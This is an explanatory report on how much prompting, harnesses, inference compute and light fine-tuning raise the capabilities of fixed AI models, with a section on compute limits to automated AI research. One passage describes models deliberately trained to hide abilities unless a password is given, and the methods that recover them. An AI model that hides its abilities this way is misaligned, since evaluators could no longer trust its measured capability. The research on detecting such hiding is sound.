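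Thangarajah and colleagues also made their own records by running another model, GLM-4.7, inside Claude Code. They had it write a plan before changing any code and kept only the 576 attempts that fixed the bug. A model fine-tuned on these records improved in several harnesses that were not used in its training.

### How much of the gain came from longer answers

When OpenAI announced o1, it showed scores on the AIME mathematics competition rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. Ord tried to separate the two effects in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025).

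Ord plotted the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, against the number of tokens it wrote at different settings. With tokens on a logarithmic scale, the points lie close to a straight line. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Ord assumes was the base model, falls slightly below that line. Its vertical distance from the line is the gain from training when answers are the same length. The rest of the improvement comes from writing longer answers.

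| Test | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Practice version of AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH, the longest answers used about 30 times as many tokens as the base model's. Epoch AI had divided the gain about equally, but unlike Ord's method, its estimate did not correct for the extra tokens that the new model wrote even with thinking switched off.

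The split depends on which base model was used, and Anthropic has not confirmed this. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had other improvements, reinforcement learning would account for even less of the gain at equal length. The problem gets worse with later models. Ord points out that outsiders can compare only released models, which also differ in data, size and other training. Public comparisons therefore can't show how much of the progress between generations comes from more reinforcement learning.

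The 28 points on MATH needed both the training and the extra tokens, so they are not a training-free gain either. Ord's division is better evidence of who pays for the improvement than of what caused it.

Another objection is that newer models use more tokens partly because they take on longer jobs, as Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues. If a job would take a person twice as long and the model uses twice as many tokens on it, the model is no more expensive relative to human labour. This doesn't affect Ord's figures, because all the models answered the same questions, but it weakens any inference from rising token use to unsustainable costs. Redwood Research illustrates the point with invented data, though, and offers its view of 2025 as a suspicion.

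### What the base model could already do

Training can absorb a technique with little extra training if the base model already has the ability. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* compares pre-training to building a Formula 1 car's chassis and engine, and post-training to the adjustments the team makes during the season. The open model OLMoE Instruct, for example, improved from 35 to 48 on its developers' set of tests with most of its pre-training unchanged. The article also argues that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can improve a model's mathematics more than training on millions of worked examples, which would be surprising if the model were learning the mathematics from scratch. The rival view is that post-training teaches new skills, and one project did keep improving a model's mathematics with up to 14.3 million worked examples.

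Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested the idea by steering base models without changing their weights. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers. Adding a fixed list to these, called a steering vector, can make a certain kind of output more likely. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Software sorted the sentences that a reasoning model wrote into 5 to 15 categories, based on the numbers inside the model. Typical kinds of reasoning step are checking a result and going back to try another approach.
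2. For each category, the researchers fitted a vector that made the base model more likely to continue as the reasoning model would.
3. In the test, both models processed the same text. Where they preferred different next tokens, the reasoning model's internal numbers determined the category, and the software added the matching vector to the base model, which then wrote the token.

The table shows results for two reasoning models built from Qwen2.5-32B. The first was trained with reinforcement learning, and the second was distilled from DeepSeek-R1 by fine-tuning on its written solutions.

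| Reasoning model | Test | Base model alone | Base model with steering | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | GSM8K | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | MATH500 | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% |
| Distilled | GSM8K | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% |
| Distilled | MATH500 | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% |

On average, steering closed 76% of the gap for four models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for four distilled ones. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use kinds of reasoning it already has, while distillation adds new ones. The 76% average somewhat overstates the result. On MATH500, steering closed 95% of the gap for the smallest model, where the gap was only 9 points, but 50% and 60% for the two largest. Steering also can't replace training, because the trained model has to run alongside the base model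 to decide when to steer.

Timing seems to be the hard part. When Venhoff and colleagues applied a randomly chosen category's vector, steering closed only 20 to 28% of the gap, compared with about 77% for the full method on the same models. Zhang and colleagues tried to imitate the trained model with a rule that inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens. The base model's score on AIME problems fell from 10.0% to 6.3%, and all 282 answers with six or more insertions were wrong, although the trained model used "Wait" nearly as often.

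Other evidence suggests that finding an ability inside a base model does not always make it usable. Backtracking is the step in which a model abandons a line of reasoning. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports that steering vectors for backtracking derived from the base model triggered it in the reasoning model but not in the base model itself. Together with the power-sampling results of Karan and Du, these experiments support a limited version of the elicitation view, in which much of what reinforcement learning adds on school and competition mathematics was already within the base model's reach, but bringing it out without training takes either many extra tokens or help from a trained model.

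### A search that a model of the same size could not absorb

If training can absorb a prompt, it might also absorb a whole harness. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) tested this with a teacher and a student. The teacher was a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, inside a harness that arranges calls in a tree. Several calls solve a problem independently, further calls each combine a few of those solutions into a new one, and a last call writes the final answer. The student was the same model without the harness, fine-tuned to write the teacher's entire transcript in a single call.

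On competition mathematics, the plain model solved about 31% of the problems. The teacher reached 43.6% with 85 calls per problem, while the student levelled off near 36%. Training therefore gave the student about 5 of the 12 or 13 points that the harness added. Fine-tuning more of the student's weights made little difference. A larger student, with 4 billion weights, outscored the teacher, but larger models are better at mathematics before they see any transcripts, so learning from the harness does not fully explain its score.

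Gai and colleagues' smaller experiments were easier to interpret because they trained those models from scratch. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a teacher that used a standard search method solved 99% of the ordinary puzzles. Students of the same size solved far fewer, regardless of the number of transcripts or the length of training. Larger students reduced the gap from 65 points to 13. With a different harness, which undoes unpromising moves, the largest students outperformed their teacher.

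A longer chain of thought could also replace the harness. On arithmetic expressions with 20 operations, a small model was still well behind its harnessed version when it had learned to write out 18 of the steps, but matched it at 19 or more.

Gai and colleagues also prove that some harnesses can do more than a student model that gives short answers can learn to do, however well it is trained. Their proof uses the task of deciding whether any route connects a starting town to a destination on a map of one-way roads.

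With a harness, the model only has to answer questions such as "Is there a road from A to B?", each of which takes one table lookup. The harness keeps a list of the towns reached so far. It asks the model about roads from each newly reached town, adds any new towns those roads lead to, and stops when it finds no more. For N towns, this takes at most N² questions. The system always gets the right answer, even though the model never has to work out a route.

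The student has to decide from the whole map, with a fixed number of layers and only a short chain of thought. The argument that it must fail on some maps runs as follows:

- Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a single pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the fixed-depth circuit class.
- A short chain of thought doesn't help. "Short" here means that its length grows only with the logarithm of the input. If the map takes a million symbols to describe, the chain might be 20 tokens long, and with two possible tokens there are only about a million such chains. A circuit can check all of them side by side, which makes it wider but barely deeper.
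- Finding a route belongs to NL, the problems that a computer can solve with a tiny memory if it is allowed lucky guesses. It has to remember only the current town and guess the next road. It is also one of the hardest problems in NL, because very simple circuits can turn any other NL problem into a map.
- A student that handled every map would therefore put all of NL inside TC⁰.

The proof assumes that this last step is impossible (NL ⊄ TC⁰). Most complexity theorists believe this, but no one has proved it, and the argument fails if it is false.

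The theorem also has little bearing on a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens, because Merrill and Sabharwal's results imply that a transformer with a long enough chain of thought can find the route. The theorem does not directly explain the gap in competition mathematics either, since the student wrote out a long transcript there. Gai and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, so a different training method might have done better on that task.

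Even where a model could in theory absorb the gains from a harness, the transcripts can be too long to train on. QED-Nano, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes olympiad proofs, improves from 40.0% to 56.9% on a proof benchmark when run in its developers' harness, which uses about 22 times as many tokens. One transcript from that harness runs to about 1.5 million tokens, which Gai and colleagues judged several times too long for any training they could do.

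### Which tool gains training can capture

Some tools do work that a model could learn to do, and others supply information that it doesn't have. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for tools that read text, parse charts or enlarge part of a picture. A vision model normally receives a reduced version of a large image, so the researchers ran each tool again on the reduced version. If its output still led to the right answer, the necessary detail had survived, and the tool was only doing a computation. Otherwise, the tool depended on detail that the model never received.

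They then trained one model with tools and an otherwise identical one without, and tested both without tools. Among questions where the detail had survived, the first model solved up to 19% that the second got wrong, though this fell to 14% by the end of training. Where the detail was lost, the figure stayed around 2%, no more than noise. Supplying those images at higher resolution made the questions nearly as learnable as the others.

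Ordinary training thus absorbed only a little, and then lost part of it, because the reward did not require the model to manage without the tool. Cui and colleagues trained for this by gradually withdrawing the tools, having the model write what it expected the tool to return, and rewarding it for matching the real output. This raised the 14% to 42%, and the trained model answered 3.6 times as fast as one that calls tools. The best tool-using model still led on OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, by 88.2% to 81.2%.

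The same distinction probably applies to text. Training could teach a model to search for the name it has just found, as the optimized harness did in the question about a film's producer. But it can't give the model the contents of a page written next year, or the result of a test on code that doesn't exist yet.

### Dependence on the training harness

A model trained on records from a harness learns that harness's command formats and conventions as well as good problem-solving. Thangarajah and colleagues took four models fine-tuned on agent work, and the models they were fine-tuned from, and ran them in four harnesses. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each model solved.

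| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 29.0% | 23.2% | 18.4% | 8.0% |
| SWE-Lego, from Qwen3-32B | 52.6% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 37.6% |
| SERA, from Qwen3-32B | 54.2% | 33.4% | 35.8% | 26.4% |
| Nex-N1, from Qwen3-32B | 50.5% | 50.8% | 26.2% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, original | 25.2% | 26.8% | 27.6% | 14.0% |
| Nebius, from Qwen3-30B | 49.7% | 46.0% | 35.8% | 20.4% |

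The 29-point loss that Liu and Han cite is for the Nebius model, which was trained on OpenHands records and then run in mini-SWE-agent. SWE-Lego lost 44 points in OpenCode, but mainly because OpenCode could not read the format of its tool calls, so the drop reflects incompatible software more than a loss of skill.

Thangarajah and colleagues stress that the original models' scores varied less between harnesses. This is true in points, but the originals also had lower scores in OpenHands to begin with. The original Qwen3-32B scored 72% lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands, while the fine-tuned Nebius model scored 59% lower. Outside OpenHands, the fine-tuned models beat their originals in 11 of 12 comparisons, so some of what they learned carried over to other harnesses. However, the Nebius model kept only about a quarter of its gain in mini-SWE-agent.

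In other experiments, the share of the training gain that survived a change of harness ranged from about half to less than zero. *SKT* (2026) trained a small model to use written guides to particular tasks, and about half of the gain survived. In *Orchard* (2026), scores on software repairs fell more steeply, from 53.5–57.9% in the training harness to 19.0–28.0% in a different one. In *CoTrace* (2026), supervised fine-tuning lowered a model's score in the mini-SWE-agent harness from 34.7% to 24.7%. The score rose to 35.0% when the fine-tuned model ran in the harness developed alongside it, largely because far fewer attempts ended without any fix.

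Training a model in several harnesses helps when gains from one harness transfer poorly to another. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained a model in one harness, ZeroClaw, which raised its score by 13.5 points there but only 4.6 points in Codex. Training in three harnesses, including Codex, raised the Codex score by 20.3 points. This shows that a model can learn several harnesses at once, but it doesn't show that the model will do well in a new one. Nex-N1 was trained on records in many formats and still did poorly in mini-SWE-agent.

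*Harness-S* (2026) looks for tasks that a model fails in its usual harness but solves in a modified version of it, then trains the model to solve them in the usual one. This model did better in Claude Code and OpenClaw than one trained on a fixed mixture of harnesses, but it still scored highest in the harness it had trained in.

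## Whether a fixed model's gains run out

When a developer releases a new model, most people stop working on the old one. The old model may still have abilities that a later prompt or harness would bring out, or there may be little left to find. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, and few experiments address the question directly.

### Three hypotheses

The small-stock hypothesis is that developers have already found most of what they can elicit from a model by the time they release it. The large-overhang hypothesis is that a lot remains and takes years to find. The renewal hypothesis is that people find most of a model's gains fairly quickly, but a stronger model makes new gains possible because some techniques work only above a certain level of ability. In the 2022 experiments, for example, step-by-step prompting lowered the scores of the smallest models and raised those of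 the largest.

The best test would be to run an old model in the newest harness and compare its new score with its score at release and with its successors' scores.

| Hypothesis | Old model in the newest harness | New model in the newest harness |
|---|---|---|
| Small stock | Scores about the same as at release | Gains little |
| Large overhang | Keeps improving for years and may catch up with its successors | Gains a lot, mostly long after release |
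| Renewal | Improves for a while, then levels off below its successors | Gains more than the old model did |

The answer could also differ between tasks.

### The debate

In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt judged that harnesses had brought "extremely minimal gains" on general autonomous software engineering, a view close to the small-stock hypothesis. One reader objected that deep-research systems, which search the web repeatedly and write a report, were a clear success for harnesses. OpenAI's system scored about 27% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The search company Perplexity built a rival in about two weeks, too little time for much training, and it scored about 21%.

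Greenblatt replied that the claim covered only very general work, and that people had done better in narrower areas, such as writing low-level code for AI chips. He also expected that training a model with a few general tools would provide most of the gain from an elaborate harness. The Perplexity example shows that a harness can help a lot, but if the gain took two weeks to find, it is poor evidence that such gains stay hidden for years.

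In a later online debate, a researcher at the AI company Conjecture argued that existing models have a large overhang of untapped abilities. The researcher said that companies move on to the next model before they understand the current one, and that most of GPT-3's known abilities were unknown when OpenAI released it. GPT-3's first users couldn't have named those abilities, so by this argument it proves little if people can't name an untapped ability in today's models. Davidson and colleagues likewise expected models already in use to keep improving as people discovered new techniques.

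One critic replied that METR's work on GPT-4's harness had achieved less than waiting six months for better post-training would have. Another participant objected that building coding agents isn't METR's main business, but METR's harness had beaten many commercial ones of the time on METR's own tasks. A third asked whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months earlier could, with the best possible elicitation, match current ones. This is the right question, because an old model can improve a lot and still fall short of current models.

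Others thought the overhang had shrunk or held steady since GPT-4, because reinforcement learning now brings out the abilities that are easiest to reach. On this view, an overhang is most likely in messy tasks whose results are hard to check, which developers train for less. Very heavy spending on inference might also let users preview abilities 6 to 12 months early, but at a price few would pay.

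The researcher Aaron Scher argues that nobody has fully elicited a major model since BERT, a family of language models Google introduced in 2018. Thousands of researchers spent years finding uses for BERT. Developers now replace a base model in about a year and a flagship in a few months, and the tasks people care about change every couple of years, most recently from chat to agents that write code. However, Scher counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as elicitation, which both involve training. Much of the untapped capability could therefore exist but be impossible to reach without training.

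Developers may also neglect old models because working on new ones brings larger gains. One participant compared this with computer chips, where manufacturers turned to multi-core processors only after an easier way to make chips faster had stopped working. If so, the size of the overhang will stay unknown as long as training new models continues to bring larger gains.

### Old models in new harnesses

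Nobody appears to have tested one model with several years of harnesses and compared it with its successors at each stage. A few results come close. *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos, March 2024) collected scores for two OpenAI models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Method | Published | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
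| Plain prompt | | 48.1% | 79% (average of four papers) |
| ReAct | October 2022 | 56.9% | |
| Reflexion | March 2023 | 68.1% | 91.0% |
| LATS | October 2023 | 86.9% | 94.4% |

With LATS, GPT-3.5 outperformed plain GPT-4. LATS removed about three quarters of each model's failures, and GPT-4 with LATS still scored 7.5 points higher than GPT-3.5 with LATS. Kapoor and colleagues found that simple retries with software tests work about as well as LATS. People could have tried such retries as soon as GPT-3.5 came out, so its gain from LATS is weak evidence of a large overhang.

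The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a longer record for software repairs. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the strongest model in a basic ReAct harness with the strongest agent anyone had built at the time. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the better harnesses raised the success rate by almost 40%. For most of the period, the newest model in the basic harness did not match the previous generation's best agent, so a good harness helped about as much as a new generation of model, or more. The gap has since begun to narrow, but AISI can't tell whether harnesses now matter less, the benchmark is close to its maximum, or harness builders have yet to catch up with the latest models.

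Claude 3.5 Sonnet fits the earlier part of that record. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites work by Pimpale and colleagues in which the model scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with stronger elicitation. The higher score is well above the 52.8% that its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored in mini-SWE-agent and close to the 63.2% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in a fuller harness, although the set-ups differed too much for a close comparison.

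CORE-Bench gives the clearest sign that newer models can renew the gains from scaffolding. Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude Code beat the later Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent, but it fell well behind both once they used Claude Code too. Synopticon Research's *Harness Effect* (2026), which uses slightly different baselines, puts the gain from Claude Code at 17.8 points for Sonnet 4, 24.4 for Sonnet 4.5 and 35.6 for Opus 4.5, and concludes that newer Claude models benefit more. Opus 4.1 doesn't fit this pattern, because it did worse with Claude Code than with CORE-Agent. The newer models' larger gains may also reflect Anthropic tuning them for its own harness.

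Other results are harder to use. The lack of improvement across 35 releases of Qwen Code suggests that the gains available from a fixed model are small, at least for one product and one kind of task. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a major upgrade in February 2026, after which existing models scored significantly higher. The upgrade changed the test environment, the token limits and the harness, so any of the three could have raised the scores.

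An automated search can find gains that people missed. In Hugging Face's *Don't Train the Model, Evolve the Harness* (2026), a search rewrote the harness around a fixed open-weight model for legal work. On tasks not used in the search, the model met 80.1% of the grading criteria, up from 63.4%. It fully completed only 5.0% of the tasks, up from 0%, but that score placed it between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6.

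These results count against the strict claim that a fixed model has only a small stock of possible gains, because old models often gained a lot after release. They don't show an old model permanently catching up, since the newest model still led on both HumanEval and CORE-Bench once every model had the better harness. Most of the comparisons cover months rather than years, so they can't rule out further gains being found slowly over a longer period.

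### Why the ceiling is hard to measure

In one sense, a fixed model's gains must run out. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) defines a ceiling, V\*(W), as the best result that a model with weights W can reach in any harness it could build for itself. The best result so far can only rise, and it can't pass the ceiling, so improvements must eventually shrink. A harness that retrains the model can raise the ceiling, but then the gain is no longer training-free. The argument doesn't show how high the ceiling is or how long it takes to reach. *Audit the Scaffold* notes that finding out would take an experiment with fixed weights and varied harnesses, which its own data do not provide.

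If people write the harness, the ceiling also depends on how much knowledge they may put into it. In the experiments with questions about people's beliefs, one harness answered every question with code and rules, leaving the model nothing to do. A useful definition of the ceiling therefore has to limit both the knowledge in the harness and the inference compute it may use.

The compute limit matters a lot on some tests. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The models ran in a simple harness that summarised old text and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt.

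| Benchmark | Usual limit, in tokens | New limit, in tokens | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (hard medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

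An attempt counted as a success if any of its answers was correct, so these figures are closer to coverage than to what a user would get. In half of the attempts, the software also gave the model feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with that feedback and 8.3 without it. The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems.

On Terminal-Bench, all six models were still improving when they reached the new limit, so even this study didn't find where their gains stop. Sometimes the tasks are too easy to show this. AISI found that without a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the newest models succeeded so often on its narrow cybersecurity tasks that it could no longer calculate how long a task they could handle.

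The study by McFadyen and colleagues also supports renewal. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier, while later models generally kept improving with more tokens. In a further analysis of six benchmarks, newer models solved more tasks at least twice on every benchmark, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Testing with a fixed token limit therefore underestimates newer models more than older ones. All the models used the same harness, so the result applies to longer runs but may not apply to better harnesses.

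Larger models may have more capability to elicit. Venhoff and colleagues steered base models towards the behaviour of distilled reasoning models and found that larger base models closed noticeably more of the gap. They suggest that these models can already do more of the kinds of reasoning that distillation teaches.

### Fine-tuning as a measure of hidden ability

A person looking for a better prompt has to guess, whereas fine-tuning calculates which changes to the weights would improve the result. Fine-tuning can therefore find an ability that no one has managed to bring out with a prompt, but it is hard to tell whether the training brought out the ability or taught it.

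One approach is to hide an ability on purpose and test which methods recover it. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) trained models to show certain abilities only when the prompt contained a password, then tried to elicit those abilities without the password. Fine-tuning worked best. Putting solved examples in the prompt and writing the start of the model's answer worked fairly well, but steering the model's internal activations did not. A deliberately hidden ability may be easier or harder to find than one that nobody has noticed, so the ranking of methods is more useful than the exact success rates.

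Another approach is to restrict the training so tightly that it can't teach much. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can recover up to half the gap between a model's performance before and after fine-tuning. *Bits That Count* measures how much information a model has to learn from the training examples before it improves on new ones. A few bits from a single example can be enough to unlock much of the model's best performance on an ability it already has, while a new ability takes much more information.

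*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested this idea on Gemma 3, a Google model known to express emotional distress in some circumstances. The researchers trained a small set of added weights, and updating 5% of them brought out the distress about as strongly as updating all of them. Teaching the model to answer English questions in Greek, or to mention birds in almost every sentence, took at least 25%. All three behaviours are habits rather than skills, but the same comparison could distinguish hidden skills from new ones.

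A fine-tuned model's score can also predict what a prompt will eventually achieve. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) shows that fixing the first two tokens of a base model's answer can bring its performance close to that of the same model after reinforcement learning. The cue works because of associations in the training text. When the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in that text, "Think duck duck goose" became about as good at prompting the model to reason. This unused ability in base models was found years after the first step-by-step prompts. It offers much less to users of released models, whose developers have already brought out the same ability through training.

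Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between estimating what a model could do by prompting a version that doesn't refuse requests and by fine-tuning the model for the specific task. Fine-tuning usually gives the tighter estimate, but it can overestimate training-free gains if the training teaches the model something new, or underestimate them if a harness would give the model information that isn't in its weights.

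### How large the elicitation gap is

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test measures and what the model could do with better elicitation. Starace measured part of this gap by running five models in three harnesses on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. The first harness was a ReAct loop, the second wrote a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater. Starace predicted beforehand that the harness would matter less for stronger models.

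The results contradicted the prediction. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7, the strongest of the three Claude models, had the widest gap between its scores with its best and worst harnesses, at 28 points. The gap was 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.5. Since GPT-5.5 is also a flagship, a model's family seemed to affect the gap more than its strength did.

The control loop probably accounts for less than the full 28-point gap. That figure excludes runs that a software fault spoiled, and counting them as failures halves the gap to 14 points. The ReAct harness had a different web tool from the other two, which may explain some of the difference. Starace also switched off the models' built-in reasoning to save money, so a harness that makes the model write a plan may mostly restore what was lost.

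*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found gaps of only 0 to 8 points between harnesses running the same model. Neither study included a search for the best harness, so both measure the spread among a few available ones, and the true elicitation gap could be larger.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) helps explain how a harness can affect a strong model's performance. On CORE-Bench, agents succeeded 95.2% of the time when they found the cause of a fault and fixed it directly, but 67.8% of the time when they abandoned the original code and rewrote it. They chose the direct fix in 82% of cases in OpenAI's Codex harness but only 49% in CORE-Agent. The rewrites may have involved harder faults, so the harness may not explain the whole difference in success.

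Two other figures are easy to mistake for a single model's elicitation gap. *The Capability Frontier* estimates that 21 models together could make 82% fewer errors than the best one alone at the same cost, assuming a perfect way to choose among models and runs. *Frontier Lag* (2026) audits published evaluations and finds, in Starace's summary, that the typical paper tested models 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or almost nine months at the recent pace of about 15 points a year. This lag mainly reflects the age of the models academics test.

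### A forecast from 2024

Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to predict how fast a fixed model would improve after release. They started with the techniques surveyed by Davidson and colleagues, added more, and estimated each one's compute-equivalent gain on an average task. They then combined the gains within each of five categories. The overall estimate depends heavily on guesses about overlap, because multiplying the category totals for late 2023 as if the categories didn't overlap would give a factor of about 860 million.

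To allow for overlap between categories, they sorted the totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and gave each one less weight than the last:

total gain = C₀ · C₁^M · C₂^(M²) · C₃^(M³) · C₄^(M⁴).

They set M at 0.6, largely by judgement. The formula then gives about 45,000 from their totals of 169 for training data, 161 for choosing among solutions, 45 for prompting, 44 for harnesses and 16 for tools. The trend was a factor of 10 a year, or between 4 and 40 for other plausible values of M.

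Lifland and colleagues warned readers not to take the number too seriously and called for experiments. They also expected diminishing returns on any single model. For example, they thought it practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming without retraining it, which would keep the gain on that task below 10,000.

Nobody seems to have tested the forecast directly. If gains came at the forecast rate of a factor of 10 a year, then by mid-2026 the GPT-4 of June 2023 should have matched a plain model trained with a thousand times the compute. No published result shows anything like this across a broad range of tasks. The first reasoning models gained about a factor of 10 over GPT-4o within months, which fits the forecast, but that required reinforcement learning. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds even faster progress, 16- to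 60-fold a year, but it compares successive new models.

The forecast looks less extreme if it covers only training-free methods. Applying the same formula to prompting and harnesses alone gives a factor of 26 in May 2020, when few-shot prompting was the only entry, and about 440 in October 2023, which is growth of about 2.3-fold a year. A single model's gains may grow more slowly, because the estimates come from several models and the later harnesses used much more inference compute. METR's work on GPT-4 yielded perhaps a factor of 2 in total.

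## Whether AI research could advance this way on a fixed stock of compute

If the stock of AI chips stopped growing and AI systems did most of the research, companies could still train new models, but they couldn't keep making the training runs larger. Tom Davidson, who led the 2023 survey of post-training enhancements, thinks progress might continue for some time anyway. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), he argues that there are several routes to better AI, including better harnesses, and that researchers need only one that compute doesn't hold back.

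### A formula for the bottleneck

The usual objection is that researchers have to test their ideas, and tests take compute. If a company added a million AI researchers and no chips, most of them would soon be waiting to run experiments. Economists have a standard formula for work that needs two inputs, and Davidson applies it to AI research:

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

Y is the pace of progress in AI software, K is compute and L is research labour, which here comes from AI systems. Each is set to 1 today. The weight α sets the importance of compute relative to labour, and Davidson uses 0.5. The exponent ρ describes how easily one input can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes Y = K^α · L^(1−α), so each extra unit of labour raises Y, but by less than the one before. If ρ is negative, a shortage of one input limits how much the other can add to Y.

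If K stays at 1 and L grows without limit, a negative ρ makes L^ρ shrink towards zero, and Y approaches α^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 and α = 0.5, this limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. With those values, even an unlimited supply of AI researchers could make software progress only 32 times as fast as today.

| Research labour, relative to today | Pace if ρ = 0 | Pace if ρ = −0.2 | Pace if ρ = −0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
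| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 5.7 |

The last column is close to Epoch AI's version of the objection, which Davidson quotes. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it used one from American manufacturing, where economists estimate an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.7 between labour and capital. Since σ = 1/(1 − ρ), ρ is about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that an acceleration driven by software alone would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. Estimates for other parts of the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, which gives maximum speeds from about 2 to 100 times today's.

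A sixfold speed-up would still be dramatic, but it might not last. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and once extra labour stops helping, nothing offsets that growing difficulty.

### Why Davidson expects a weaker bottleneck

Davidson doubts that manufacturing studies are a good guide to AI research. In those studies, the ratio of labour to capital changed by about twofold, while automated research could multiply labour by thousands. The studies also measured the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers could also become faster and smarter. Finally, research depends on experiments, and the same chips can run twice as many at a given level of ability when algorithms become twice as efficient.

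A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs matter for algorithmic progress. Davidson replies that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of compute for ten years, so the world can now run fewer experiments of that size. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

The last argument in Forethought's article, which lists its arguments roughly from least to most important, is that AI research can advance by several routes. The formula assumes that the weakest link in research sets the pace, but Davidson thinks the routes are alternatives. Small experiments might predict the results of large ones, AI might design much better experiments, harnesses might "take you very far", or models might produce ever better training data. Each route has its own ρ, and researchers would move to whichever has the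 best, so compute would stop progress only if it limited every route.

Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. This rests partly on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that a maximum speed below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat so. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra chips.)

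The formula's weak point, at least for harnesses, is that it describes the speed of progress but not the point where a particular method runs out. A harness can't take a fixed model past what its weights allow, and the old models tested in newer harnesses gained a lot but still finished behind their successors. Better harnesses could sustain progress for a few months between training runs. Sustaining it for years would require new models, even if those took no more compute to train than the last ones.

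### Two estimates from the AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ in AI research itself. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. If compute can replace labour, companies should buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In their model,

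ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/r),

where K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the average wage and r the price of renting compute. They estimated σ at 2.58, well above 1, so labour and compute would be good substitutes and there would be no ceiling.

They then replaced compute as an input with the number of near-frontier experiments, meaning research compute divided by the compute for training models. The price of these experiments rose faster than wages because the models kept growing. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Whitfill and Wu calculate that an intelligence explosion on fixed compute would then require each discovery to make the next one easier to find, which they consider fairly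 implausible.

Neither estimate is robust. The researchers had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant by assumption. It also puts training compute on both sides of the second regression, leaving little variation for prices to explain. The first estimate drops from above 1 to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated another way, although the margin of error includes 1.

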